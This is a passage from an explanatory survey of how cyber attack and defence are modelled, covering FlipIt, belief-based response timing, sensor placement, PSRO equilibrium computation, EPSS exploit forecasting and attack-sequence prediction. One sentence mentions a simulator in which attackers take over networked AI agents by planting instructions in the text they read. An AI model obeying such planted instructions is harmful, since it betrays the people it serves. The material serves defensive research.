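The defender's own optimum gives the attacker's rate. Moving slightly faster costs the defender k<sub>0</sub> per extra move and reduces the attacker's share by α<sub>1</sub>/(2α<sub>0</sub>²) per extra move. At the optimum these are equal, so α<sub>1</sub> = 2k<sub>0</sub>α<sub>0</sub>². Substituting the defender's rate gives

α<sub>1</sub> = k<sub>0</sub>/(2k<sub>1</sub>²).

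This is lower than the defender's rate whenever k<sub>0</sub> is below k<sub>1</sub>, as the derivation assumed.

When each move costs the defender k<sub>0</sub> = 0.1 and the attacker k<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, the defender moves 2.5 times a day and the attacker 1.25 times. The attacker is in control 25% of the time but spends 0.25 on moves, for a payoff of zero. The defender is in control 75% of the time and also spends 0.25, for a payoff of 0.5.

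As in the alarm game, the attacker's payoffs determine what the defender does. If cleaning the machine cost half as much, the defender would still clean it 2.5 times a day, but the attacker would slow down to 0.625 moves a day and hold the machine 12.5% of the time. A defender who misjudges the attacker's cost can do much worse. If k<sub>1</sub> is really 0.1 and the defender still moves 2.5 times a day, the attacker's best response is to move about 3.5 times a day and hold the machine 65% of the time.

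### What the attacker learns about the schedule

Commitment helps here too. If the attacker knows the defender's rate before starting, the defender can announce a rate just above 2.5, and the attacker stays away. The defender then keeps control all the time, for a payoff of about 0.75 instead of 0.5. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that driving the attacker out is the defender's best plan unless the attacker's moves cost less than about 54% of the defender's, in which case it would take too many moves. With k<sub>0</sub> = 0.2 and k<sub>1</sub> = 0.1, for example, the defender does best by moving about once every three days and keeping control 12.5% of the time. They conclude that defenders should lower the cost of cleaning, for instance by running services on virtual machines that can be rebuilt quickly from a clean copy.

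A regular schedule fails against an attacker who also learns when the last move was made. Someone with a stolen password can detect a reset by trying to log in, but the reset doesn't show the defender whether anyone had stolen the password. The attacker can steal the new password right after each reset and so hold the account almost all the time. To make this unprofitable, the defender has to move more than 1/k<sub>1</sub> times a day, or more than five times in the example.

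The defender can remedy this by drawing the gaps between moves from an exponential distribution, which makes a move equally likely in the next minute however long ago the last one was. Knowing the time of the last move then doesn't help the attacker. With the example's costs, the defender still needs an average of five moves a day to drive the attacker out completely, but falling short does much less damage. At 4.5 moves a day, a defender on a fixed schedule loses the resource almost entirely, while one using exponential gaps keeps control about 75% of the time, according to the formulas of van Dijk and colleagues.

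They also simulated a schedule that waits for a fixed time after each move before the random gap begins. When the attacker's moves cost twice as much as the defender's, as in the example, this schedule raised the defender's payoff from 0.5 to 0.72. It was an open question whether another schedule would do better.

FlipIt gives a clear answer on how often to reinstall a machine, but it leaves out most of an intrusion. Every move succeeds, and there is no route from one machine to the next. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended the game to several resources, because real systems usually have more than one to attack. The assumed motive is a bigger limitation. Van Dijk and colleagues apply the game to whole organisations only where the attacker wants lasting control rather than to complete a single mission. The game therefore fits a spy who wants every new design the manufacturer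 produces, but not a thief who needs to copy the files once.

### Keeping track of a hidden intruder

In FlipIt, the defender learns about the attacker only by making a move, which reduces the defender's payoff. Real defenders also receive alerts, many of them false. A partially observable stochastic game models these alerts as observations. The defender cannot see the state s, such as which machines the intruder controls. It sees only an observation o, such as the number of alerts in the last hour, which occurs with probability z(o | s).

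The defender therefore works with a belief b, which gives each possible state a probability. After each step the defender updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ z(o | s′) Σ<sub>s</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> b(s) π(a | b, s) f(s′ | s, d, a).

Here d is the defender's action, a is the attacker's, π is the attacker's strategy, and f is the probability of moving from state s to state s′. The sums give the predicted probability of each new state before any alerts arrive, and z then adjusts it for what the defender observed. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

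Take a network with just two states, "clean" and "intruder inside". Suppose an intrusion begins in any given hour with a probability of 2%, and that an hour is noisy, with many alerts, 10% of the time in a clean network and 60% of the time with an intruder inside. If the network starts clean, one noisy hour raises the defender's belief in an intruder to

0.02 × 0.6 / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 11%.

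A second noisy hour in a row raises the belief that an intruder is inside to 47%, and a third raises it to 85%. If the second hour is quiet, the belief falls to 6%. A honeypot gives much stronger evidence, because staff have no reason to use it. If something touches the honeypot in 0.1% of clean hours and 20% of hours with an intruder inside, a single touch raises the belief from 2% to 80%.

A strategic attacker chooses when to begin, so the 2% in this example would depend on the attacker's strategy. The defender cannot update the belief without a model of that strategy, which depends in turn on how the defender will react. The two strategies therefore have to be solved together.

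In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) models a hidden intrusion that unfolds over time as a one-sided game, as defined by Horák and colleagues (2023). Only the defender has incomplete information. The attacker sees the true state, the alerts and the defender's previous action, and can therefore calculate the defender's belief. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker tries to minimize the defender's total payoff.

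Few real intruders see this much, but the assumption is cautious. As *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* points out, a defence that wins against an attacker who sees everything also wins against one who sees less. This holds because an attacker can always ignore extra information. Even an attacker who sees everything else can run into a honeypot, because the defender's current action stays hidden. If the defender moves the honeypot at random at each step, the attacker knows only its previous location.

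The zero-sum assumption is harder to defend. The defender's payoff includes keeping services running for legitimate users, so in a zero-sum game the attacker benefits whenever the defender cuts off a customer by mistake. Whether that is realistic depends on the attacker's motive, which Hammar considers irrelevant to the study, listing financial gain, espionage and activism among the possibilities. An activist might welcome the disruption, but a spy would prefer that the defender take no action.

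### Choosing the moment to respond

The value function of such a game is defined over beliefs, since the defender does not know the state. If the attacker's strategy is fixed, it satisfies

V(b) = max<sub>d</sub> { R(b, d) + δ Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o | b, d) V(b′) },

where R is the expected immediate payoff, P is the probability of each observation, δ is the discount factor and b′ is the updated belief. The defender weighs what an action brings now against the beliefs it may lead to.

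Solving this equation is very hard for a realistic network. Twenty machines that may each be compromised or clean have about a million possible states, so the belief is a list of about a million probabilities. The problem is PSPACE-hard even when the attacker's strategy is fixed, and finding an equilibrium is harder still. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than the NP-hard problems of the previous section.

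Hammar gets around this by looking for structure in the solution. One of the thesis's main models treats the response as an optimal stopping problem, in which the defender must decide when to act. At each step the defender either keeps watching or "stops", which means taking a defensive action that may disrupt services. The defender disrupts services needlessly by acting too early and gives the intruder time by acting too late. The defender may have several such actions to use during an intrusion.

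The best strategy is often to respond once the belief in an intrusion reaches a threshold. For a defender of the two-state network with one response left, the expected payoff of any fixed plan, such as "respond after three noisy hours", is an average of its payoffs with and without an intruder, weighted by the belief. This payoff is therefore a straight line when plotted against the belief. The payoff from waiting and then following the best plan is the highest of many such lines at each belief, which gives a convex curve (one that bends upwards). The payoff from responding immediately is a single straight line, and a straight line can be above a convex curve over only one unbroken stretch. If responding is right when the defender is certain of an intruder, that stretch must run from some threshold up to 100%. With a threshold of 40%, the defender in the example would respond after the second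 noisy hour.

Hammar proves threshold results for several versions of the problem, including one with an attacker who adapts to the defence. Finding a defence then takes much less computation, because the defender needs only a few thresholds rather than a separate instruction for every possible history of alerts. One algorithm adjusts the thresholds by trial and error in simulation, and another has both sides learn by fictitious play. The attacker in this game can calculate how close the defender is to the threshold and hold back when the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way is high.

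All of this depends on the probabilities of the alerts, which many papers assume. In a thesis, Hammar measured them on an emulated copy of a company network. The copy runs the same software as the original on virtual networks and containers, which are isolated software environments that stand in for separate machines. Simulated customers use its services while scripts carry out scans, password guessing and exploits. The intrusion detection systems record alerts, which gives one distribution of alert counts for normal operation and another for attacks. There were many false alerts, but the two distributions were clearly different. The number of alerts also rose and fell with the number of customers, so a defender who ignores the time of day could mistake a busy morning for an attack.

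Hammar feeds the measurements into a much simpler mathematical model that runs in milliseconds. Training directly on the emulated network would take too long because real commands take time to run. Hammar computes a strategy in the simple model, tests it on the emulated network and refines the model if the strategy does badly. The thesis reports that its algorithms outperformed existing methods in the scenarios tested, and describes the work as the first demonstration of optimal response on an IT infrastructure rather than only in analysis or simulation.

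This improves on assuming the probabilities, but "optimal" still means optimal for the model. The alerts came from attacks that the researchers chose and scripted, and an intruder with quieter tools would produce a different distribution of alerts. In the two-state example, if the chance of a noisy hour during an intrusion were 15% instead of 60%, three noisy hours in a row should raise the defender's belief in an intrusion to only 13%. A defender still using the 60% figure would put it at 85%. After three quiet hours, the same defender would be too confident that the network is clean.

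### Intruders who plan around the sensors

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, March 2026) also models a hidden intruder, but without alerts. It assumes that the attacker is already somewhere on an attack graph. The defender protects a fixed number of nodes with sensors that never fail, and returns at random times to inspect the network. Between visits, the attacker advances towards a target. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff is the probability of reaching a target before the defender returns. Effort does not reduce this payoff, and detection matters to the attacker only because it prevents them from reaching a target.

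The defender's visits have exponential gaps, the same timing that works in FlipIt against an attacker who knows when the last move was. If the attacker takes λ steps per day on average and the defender visits λ<sub>D</sub> times, the next event is always an attacker's step with probability λ/(λ + λ<sub>D</sub>). The attacker therefore completes at least n steps before the next visit with probability

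(λ/(λ + λ<sub>D</sub>))<sup>n</sup>.

In the experiments, the attacker moves twice as fast as the defender, so each step succeeds with probability 2/3. The attacker reaches a target two steps away 44% of the time and one five steps away 13% of the time.

The attacker chooses a route by solving a Markov decision process whose state records the current node and the number of steps taken. Three versions of the model differ in what the attacker knows about the sensors. In one, the attacker knows exactly which nodes have sensors. In another, the attacker knows nothing and treats every node as equally likely to have one. In the intermediate version, the attacker has uncertain beliefs about the sensors, which the defender can influence by leaking misleading information. The defender knows only the distribution these beliefs are drawn from.

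Kouam and Rass tested the game on attack graphs for two industrial robots and for Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application. On the graph for the MiR100, one of the robots, most routes pass through a few bottlenecks, and the best defence was the same whatever the attacker knew. With five protected nodes, the attacker succeeded 2.5% of the time against this defence, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded only the shortest paths. Unguard's graph has 33 nodes, 57 connections and no single bottleneck, and the best defence depended on what the attacker knew. The optimised defence reduced the attacker's success from about 37.5% with one protected node to 9% with five, compared with 27.5% for the shortest-path rule.

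These comparisons are mainly useful for showing when the attacker's knowledge matters. If every route goes through the same few machines, the defender can protect those machines without working out what the attacker sees. The threefold improvement on Unguard is less impressive than it looks because it is measured against guarding the shortest path, a poor defence when there are parallel routes. An AI tool produced the Unguard graph, and Kouam and Rass note that its different agents produce different graphs.

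They also prove that a defence designed for an attacker with mistaken beliefs is never worse, against that attacker, than one designed for an attacker who sees everything, and is sometimes strictly better. This is almost true by definition, but a defender who cautiously assumes that the attacker sees everything can do much worse. Suppose there are two short routes to a target, each with an 80% chance of success, and the defender has one sensor. An attacker who sees the sensor takes the other route and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender places the sensor on the right and makes the attacker believe it is on the left, the attacker never succeeds. However, the defender has to know that the deception worked, because if it failed, the attacker still succeeds 80% of the time.

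Unlike Hammar's defender, this one never learns from alerts or updates a belief about where the intruder is. The sensors clean up automatically, but the defender receives no report before its next decision. Kouam and Rass acknowledge this limitation, as well as their assumption that the sensors are perfect.

### Games that exist only as a simulator

A modeller can sometimes simulate a network without being able to write down the payoffs. Given a complete strategy for each side, the simulator can play out an intrusion and report how well each did, but there is no formula to solve. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, describe the usual method for such games, called policy-space response oracles. A policy here is a complete strategy, often a neural network that chooses an action from whatever the player can observe. The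 method starts with a few policies for each side and repeats three steps:

1. Run the simulator for every pair of attacker and defender policies, many times each, and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the table as an ordinary game, which gives a mixed strategy for each side.
3. Train a new policy for each side as a best response to the other side's mixed strategy, and add it to the set.

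The loop ends when neither new policy does better than the current mixed strategies. The older double-oracle method and the RGR heuristic that Lin and colleagues use for placing sensors also build up strategy sets by adding best responses.

The alarm game is small enough to work through by hand. At the start, the defender's only policy is to do nothing and the attacker's only policy is to wait. The attacker's best response is to attack, so "attack" joins the attacker's set. In the enlarged game the attacker always attacks, and the defender's best response is to raise the alarm, so "raise alarm" joins the defender's set. The table now contains the whole game, so its solution is the Nash equilibrium already worked out, and no new policy improves on it.

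In practice the sets never contain every possible strategy, and researchers hope that a few good ones will be enough. They measure success by exploitability, the total amount the players could gain if each changed strategy while the other's stayed fixed. If the defender in the alarm game raised the alarm only half the time and the attacker attacked 1/5 of the time, the attacker would earn 0.4 on average but could earn 2 by always attacking. The defender could gain nothing by changing, so the exploitability of that pair is 1.6.

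The first step takes most of the computing time. Solving the table takes milliseconds, and training a new policy takes a single reinforcement learning run of limited length, but filling the table requires simulating every pair of policies. With 20 policies on each side there are 400 pairs, and at 100 runs per pair that means 40,000 simulated intrusions. Adding one more policy to each side adds 41 pairs. Faster simulators help, but they usually leave out details of machines and network traffic that may have been the reason for using a simulator.

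Lanier and colleagues reduce the number of runs instead. Their method uses a learned model to predict most of the payoff table and simulates only the strategy pairs likely to affect the equilibrium, giving priority to those that both sides' mixed strategies use often and whose payoffs are uncertain. It also simulates some pairs at random, because the model's predictions don't reveal its errors on pairs that have never been simulated. Lanier and colleagues support the method with tighter bounds on the harm that payoff errors can do. In two cyber defence simulators, it found the least exploitable strategies when the simulation budget was smallest. One of the simulators represents a network of AI agents that an attacker can take over by planting instructions in the text they read. In that simulator, simulating one pair chosen by the priority rule achieved as much as simulating four chosen without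 it.

This approach places the fewest restrictions on the form of the game. The two sides can value the same outcome differently, so the game does not have to be zero-sum, and each can observe as much or as little as the simulator allows. The attacker's payoffs are still assumed, because someone has to program the simulator to score an intrusion from the attacker's point of view, and training then produces attackers that pursue that score.

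Low exploitability is also a limited guarantee. The loop can only test the attacks that training discovers, so it may stop when a better attack exists but training failed to find it. And when the game is not zero-sum, exploitability measures what the attacker could gain by deviating, which may differ from what the defender could lose. For example, the equilibrium of the alarm game, in which the defender raises the alarm 5/6 of the time, has an exploitability of zero. An attacker who switches to attacking every time earns the same as before but increases the defender's average loss from 1 to 1.67.

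## Predicting attacks from records across many networks

Almost every game described so far needs a payoff function for the attacker, which the defender usually has to guess because defenders rarely learn an attacker's motives. A model fitted to records of past attacks does not need one, and many defenders have years of logs of what attackers did. A defender can prepare for the step that most recorded intruders took next without knowing whether they wanted money, secrets or attention.

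One company's logs are not enough to predict most attacks, because most attacks reach only a small share of companies. According to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, attacks on half of the software flaws with any recorded attack never reach more than one in 5,000 organisations. A company will almost certainly have no record of such an attack until it is targeted itself. But if 10,000 organisations picked at random pool their records, there is an 86% chance that at least one has seen an attack that reaches one in 5,000.

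Past behaviour is also a reasonable guide because reusing a method that still works saves an attacker effort. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (Huff, Dale and colleagues, 2026) cites industry evidence that attackers mostly reuse a fairly small set of techniques. Anyone with the records can also check a forecast against what happened next, whereas there is no comparable test for a modeller's assumption that a database is worth 1,000 to an attacker.

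Researchers have built such models to forecast which software flaws attackers will use, what an intruder will do next and which organisations will become victims.

### Which flaws attackers will exploit

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts attacks on publicly listed software flaws, each identified by a CVE number. More than 318,000 flaws are now listed, and companies fix only a fraction of those on their machines each month. Many choose which flaws to fix by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could use it and how much harm could follow. EPSS instead estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes new EPSS scores every day.

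*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how version 3 was built. Its inputs are 1,477 facts about each flaw, including its age, the vendor, phrases in its description, the components of its CVSS score, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. The labels come from intrusion detection systems and honeypots run by Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise, which share their data. Over six and a half years, these sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of those published.

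The model is a set of decision trees. Each tree sorts flaws by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether exploit code is public, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. Jacobs and colleagues fitted the final version to data from November 2021 to October 2022. They scored every flaw as it stood on 1 December 2022 and compared the scores with the exploitation attempts that sensors recorded over the next 30 days. Splitting the data by date prevents the model from training on events later than the ones it has to predict, which a random split would allow.

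They report two measures for any rule that selects flaws to fix:

precision = exploited flaws selected / all flaws selected

recall = exploited flaws selected / all exploited flaws

*Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, which now develops the model, gives similar figures for version 4, released in March 2025.

| Selection rule | Release tested | Share of flaws selected | Precision | Recall |
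|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.7 or higher | v3 | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| EPSS of 0.36 or higher | v3 | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| CVSS of 7 or higher | v4 | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS, set for similar recall | v4 | 6% | 47% | About 75% |

The last two rows show the practical benefit most clearly. A defender using EPSS covers about the same share of the exploited flaws while fixing roughly 14,000 flaws instead of 121,000. (No company runs all the affected software, so the real numbers are smaller.)

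Defenders can also use the scores as probabilities, for example to estimate the chance that attackers will try at least one of the flaws on a server. This works only if the scores match how often attempts occur, so that about 20% of the flaws with a score of 0.2 attract one. Jacobs and colleagues found a close match. The mean squared error of the probabilities was 0.0162, which they call very low, but it is low partly because attempts are rare. Sensors recorded attempts against only some 8,000 of the 192,000 flaws that month, so giving every flaw the same average probability would have produced an error of about 0.04. The scores' error was less than half of that.

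Version 5 of EPSS replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version scores 0.633 and the old one 0.514 on the same data. The score measures how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing scores about 0.025, and a perfect model scores 1.

### A harder test for the scores

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, checked version 4 against a different record, the US government's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). They took flaws published between March and December 2025 and reconstructed their EPSS and CVSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They used each score to select 5% of the flaws, or 1,919. Over the following 180 days, 40 of all the flaws entered the catalogue, including 16 of those selected by EPSS and 5 of those selected by CVSS. Of the flaws published in the first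 quarter of 2026, 11 entered the catalogue, including 3 selected by EPSS and 4 by CVSS.

The second result does not show which score did better. So many flaws share a CVSS score of 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule, earliest publication first, decided most of the CVSS list. Other rules would have given CVSS between 1 and 5 of the 11. In the 2025 group, no tie-breaking rule could have raised CVSS above 9 of 40, so the EPSS lead there does not depend on how ties are broken. Even so, 21 of the 40 were missed by both scores.

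Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws that were already in the catalogue on day 30. The 2025 group had 92 of these, more than twice as many as entered the catalogue in the next six months. A defender who waits a month for the score to settle will therefore be late for most of the flaws that end up in the catalogue. *FORGE* (2026) cites two other studies, by Parla and by Gordeychik, which found that EPSS scores were often low or missing when serious flaws entered the catalogue. The daily updates sometimes give useful warning. For one flaw published in December 2025, the score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% at 30 days, and the flaw entered the catalogue the following March.

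An EPSS score estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw, though it is easy to misread as the chance of a break-in. Jacobs and colleagues count any recorded attempt as exploitation, even if it failed or the target did not have the flaw. The score is the same for every company, regardless of its defences or what an attacker could reach, so the manufacturer with the design files still has to decide which machines matter most. Outsiders can test the published scores but cannot rebuild them because FIRST does not release the underlying data, model or code (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025).

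### What an intruder will do next

Forecasting the next step of an intrusion requires records in order. The simplest model for such records is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current one. If n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times that technique j followed technique i in the records, the estimated probability is

P(j | i) = n<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> n<sub>ik</sub>.

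Suppose a group of companies has pooled its records of four ATT&CK techniques: phishing, running scripts on a machine (Command and Scripting Interpreter), copying stored passwords (OS Credential Dumping), and logging in to other machines (Remote Services). In 200 cases the companies know what followed scripting, and in 100 of these it was password copying, so that transition gets a probability of 0.5. With invented numbers for the rest, the full matrix might be:

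| Current technique | Next: phishing | Next: scripting | Next: password copying | Next: remote login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Scripting** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Password copying** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Remote login** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A defender who has just detected scripting should expect password copying next. To look two steps ahead, the defender adds up the routes. The probability that the second step is a remote login is

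0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.45,

compared with 0.29 for scripting and 0.26 for password copying. The defender might therefore protect the stored passwords first and then watch for unusual logins. To evaluate the matrix, researchers apply it to intrusions that they kept out of the counts and measure how often the technique with the highest probability came next.

Real defenders see alerts, not techniques. A hidden Markov model adds a second set of probabilities, for the alerts that each technique produces. Suppose that a certain alert appears in 60% of cases of password copying, 5% of cases of scripting and 10% of remote logins. If it appears right after the scripting step, the probability that the intruder is copying passwords rises from 0.5 to

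0.5 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.90.

This is the same belief update as in the stochastic games, except that the transition probabilities come from records instead of a strategy that the attacker chose in response to the defence. Nobody observed the techniques directly, so researchers usually start with rough probabilities, use them to estimate which technique caused each alert, and recalculate the probabilities from those estimates. They repeat this until the probabilities barely change.

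Both models ignore how the intruder reached the current step. For example, an intruder who runs scripts after phishing may still need a password that one who logged in remotely already has. Conditioning on the last two techniques instead of one would address this, but it requires many more probabilities. With the 227 techniques in the current ATT&CK catalogue, a one-step matrix has about 52,000 entries and a two-step version has nearly 12 million. Huff and colleagues note that records of complete attack sequences are sparse and cover some techniques far better than others. They use a variable-order Markov model, which conditions on a long history where the records contain enough examples and on a shorter one elsewhere. The model is meant to make simulated attackers behave realistically while a program learns which defences to buy, so it has not had to forecast live intrusions.

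### Neural networks and the Tiresias experiment

A recurrent neural network handles long histories differently. It processes events one at a time and keeps a list of numbers, updated at each event, that summarises the sequence so far. From that summary it calculates a score z<sub>j</sub> for every possible next event and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(next event is j) = exp(z<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(z<sub>k</sub>).

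Training adjusts the network so that the events that came next in the records get high probabilities.

The best-known early example is *Tiresias* (Shen, Mariconti and colleagues, 2018), a system built at the security company Symantec and two universities. The researchers used 3.4 billion alerts of 4,495 kinds from Symantec's intrusion prevention product, collected on 27 days from about 740,000 machines a day. They trained a neural network on alerts from some machines, then tested whether it could predict the last alert on each of the other machines from the earlier ones. On the first day, its top guess was right 83% of the time, compared with 62% for a Markov chain and 67% for a model using the last two alerts.

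Shen and colleagues show why a short history is not enough to predict attacks. In one campaign against web servers, three machines recorded overlapping sets of exploits in different orders, mixed with alerts from unrelated attacks. Based on which sequences their neural network predicted correctly, they conclude that it relied on long stretches of history, not just the last few alerts.

The system was an important demonstration of pooled telemetry, but it predicted the next alert on a machine, which may not be a particular intruder's next move. The average machine produced 176 alerts a day, which looks more like worms and automated scans than a person working through a network. Three kinds of alert, all related to Windows file sharing, made up 52% of the training data. The model was not simply predicting these every time, since the most common alerts in the test data were different and made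 up a much smaller share.

The mix of alerts still affected the results. Models trained in November 2017 were right about 83% of the time on 8 December and, without retraining, 90% on 23 December. Between those dates, one of the most common alerts, for a leaked hacking tool called DoublePulsar, became ten times rarer, probably because companies had installed patches. The later peak of 93% is therefore partly due to the mix of alerts that winter.

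*Real-time attack graph generation using intrusion alerts* (Băbălău, 2023) reports a much lower figure on a task closer to the defender's problem. The thesis used a probabilistic automaton, a network of states fitted to past alert sequences, to predict an attacker's next action, and the predictions were right 33.71% of the time. The data and categories differ too much from those of Shen and colleagues to tell which method is better, but a company considering such a tool should not assume that 80% or 90% is normal.

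### What recent high scores measure

Some newer papers report scores close to 100%. *KillChainGraph* (Singh, Dhanraj and Huang, 2025) presents a system for predicting ATT&CK techniques in each phase of an attack, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 97.5% and 99.8%. The input is a written description of a technique from the ATT&CK catalogue, and the output is the technique's name. To get enough examples, Singh and colleagues created more descriptions by replacing words with synonyms and by translating the text into another language and back.

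The scores therefore measure how well a program matches a description to its label. This is useful for sorting reports, but the test doesn't involve predicting what an attacker did. The system then links techniques in successive phases if their descriptions are similar enough. Similar wording is weak evidence that attackers use one technique after the other. For example, phishing and password copying often occur in the same intrusion, but their descriptions have little in common.

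Laboratory data can inflate scores in another way. Nadeem and colleagues give the example of CTU-13, a well-known collection of network traffic for which researchers ran malware on virtual machines. A program can identify the infected machines almost perfectly from their network addresses and port numbers alone, but this approach would rarely work on a real network.

*TPPR* (Sheng, 2025) extracts common orders of techniques from reports on past attacks and uses them to pick out an attack in a company's audit logs. In the tests, this cut a graph from 700,000 connections to 20 while keeping 91% of the important attack steps. The method helps investigators work out what has already happened, so the result does not measure how predictable an attacker's next step is.

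Wong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TGCM*, identify a problem with every model in this group. Several intruders may be in the same network at once, and the log records all their actions in a single sequence. In one real incident, someone who was probably an access broker broke into a server, and two ransomware groups, Karma and Conti, then worked in the same network. At one point, a remote login by Karma comes directly before a script that Conti probably ran. A Markov chain fitted to that log would count this as a transition from remote login to scripting, though the two actions probably came from different intruders.

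Wong and colleagues' system assigns each step to one of several intrusions before any further analysis. Real logs rarely show which intruder did what, so the researchers trained it on artificial mixtures of single attacks. It separated the intrusions in 200 staged attack scenarios better than earlier methods did. It is still unclear how often real logs contain such mixtures and how much the mixtures distort existing models.

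### Which organisations attackers will hit

A third group of models predicts victims. Shen and colleagues list earlier systems that forecast whether a company would suffer a data breach, a machine would get infected or attackers would take over a website. These forecasts give only a yes or no, without describing the attack, but that may be enough for an insurer setting a premium.

The best-known study of breaches is *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), by Yang Liu and colleagues. It used 258 measurements that anyone can make from outside an organisation's network. Some were signs of poor management, such as misconfigured servers, and others tracked spam, phishing and scanning from the organisation's addresses. Using more than 1,000 reported incidents as labels, the researchers fitted a large set of decision trees and tested it on later incidents. The model identified 90% of the victims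 and wrongly flagged 10% of the other organisations.

How useful that is depends on how common incidents are. If 100 out of 10,000 companies have an incident in a year, the model flags 90 of them and 990 companies that have no incident, so only 8% of its warnings are correct. An insurer can still use the forecast, because a flagged company is about eight times as likely as the average one to have an incident. The forecast is much less help to a flagged company in deciding what to do.

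Shared blocklists predict only which internet addresses will attack a given network. DShield, a volunteer project, collects firewall logs from many contributors. The simplest shared list contains the addresses that attacked the most contributors, but many of them will never attack a particular network. In *Highly Predictive Blacklisting* (2008), Zhang, Porras and Ullrich instead ranked addresses separately for each contributor, giving more weight to reports from contributors with similar past attackers. If most of network A's recent attackers also attacked network B, and almost none attacked network C, a new address that attacks B should rank higher on A's list than one that attacks C. The ranking also uses indirect links between contributors, much as Google's early ranking used links between web pages. Its lists predicted more attacks than the simpler ones.

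Later researchers treated the task as a recommendation problem, like suggesting films to people with similar tastes. In 2018, Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro re-examined two such systems and found that sharing records increased the number of correctly predicted attacks but also produced many false positives. Earlier studies had mostly ignored false positives, although each one may block a legitimate visitor. Attackers can also easily replace their addresses. Nadeem and colleagues describe an attacker's techniques as much harder to change, because they usually reflect the attacker's training.

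### Attacks missing from the records

All of these models depend on somebody having noticed the attack. Let f<sub>i</sub> be the true share of attacks that use technique i, and q<sub>i</sub> the chance that a sensor records it. The share of technique i in the records is

f<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> f<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub>.

If attackers use two techniques equally often, but sensors catch one 80% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the first makes up 89% of the records. Collecting a hundred times as much data from the same sensors would make that figure more precise, but would not correct it to the true share of 50%.

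Missing steps also create false sequences. When an intruder runs a script, copies passwords unnoticed and then logs in to another machine, the record shows a script followed by a remote login. If this happens often, a defender who relies on a matrix fitted to these records will give less attention to the stored passwords.

The location of the sensors also matters. EPSS version 3 relied mostly on sensors at the edge of office networks, which Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices, industrial equipment or connected household products. In an earlier critique for CERT/CC (2022), an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, a member of the EPSS working group guessed that version 2 best fitted mid-sized, English-speaking businesses in North America, and warned against relying on it to protect hospitals and factories.

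According to the same critique, intrusion detection systems recognise an attack on a particular flaw only if someone has written a signature, a rule describing that attack. At the time, only about 10% of listed flaws had one, so the other 90% could never count as exploited. Vendors write signatures for the attacks that matter most to their customers, so coverage is better than chance for companies like those customers and possibly worse than chance for others. The data has since improved. JupiterOne's *EPSS Exploration Of Exploits* lists Cisco, F5 and Efflux among the additional contributors, and EPSS version 4 added records of malware and detections on individual computers. These additions reduce the gaps but don't show how large the remaining ones are.

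Ordinary tests cannot measure the gaps either, because the labels come from the same products as the training data. EPSS version 3 had a recall of 67.8% among flaws with recorded attempts. If the sensors recorded only half of the flaws under attack, and the model missed all the others, its true recall would be 34%. Shen and colleagues likewise used Symantec's alerts both to make predictions and to check them, so failing to predict an attack that had no Symantec signature could not count as a mistake. In malware research, Nadeem and colleagues report that labels in public collections are unreliable and that researchers often combine the verdicts of many antivirus products. Testing one of those products against the combined verdict partly compares it with itself.

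An independent record such as the KEV catalogue helps, but it also has gaps. In December 2022 it included only 5.9% of the flaws for which the EPSS sensors recorded exploitation attempts, and the sensors recorded none that month for almost half of the flaws in the catalogue. CERT/CC had already cautioned that such a mismatch does not necessarily mean either source is wrong, since attackers may use different methods against the government bodies that the catalogue serves and the companies that host the sensors.

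Jacobs and colleagues think their data plausibly represent mass exploitation. But a targeted attacker might use an unreported flaw, which has no CVE number and therefore no EPSS score.

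## Estimating an attacker's preferences and habits from behaviour

Some researchers take a middle position between solving a game with guessed payoffs and counting what past intruders did next. They model the attacker as choosing between options, but use records of behaviour to estimate how the attacker chooses. In the simplest version, they estimate a single number that measures how reliably attackers pick their best option, while in the most ambitious they try to recover the whole payoff function.

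### Attackers who usually choose well

An attacker who follows quantal response picks better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(λU(i)) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(λU(j)),

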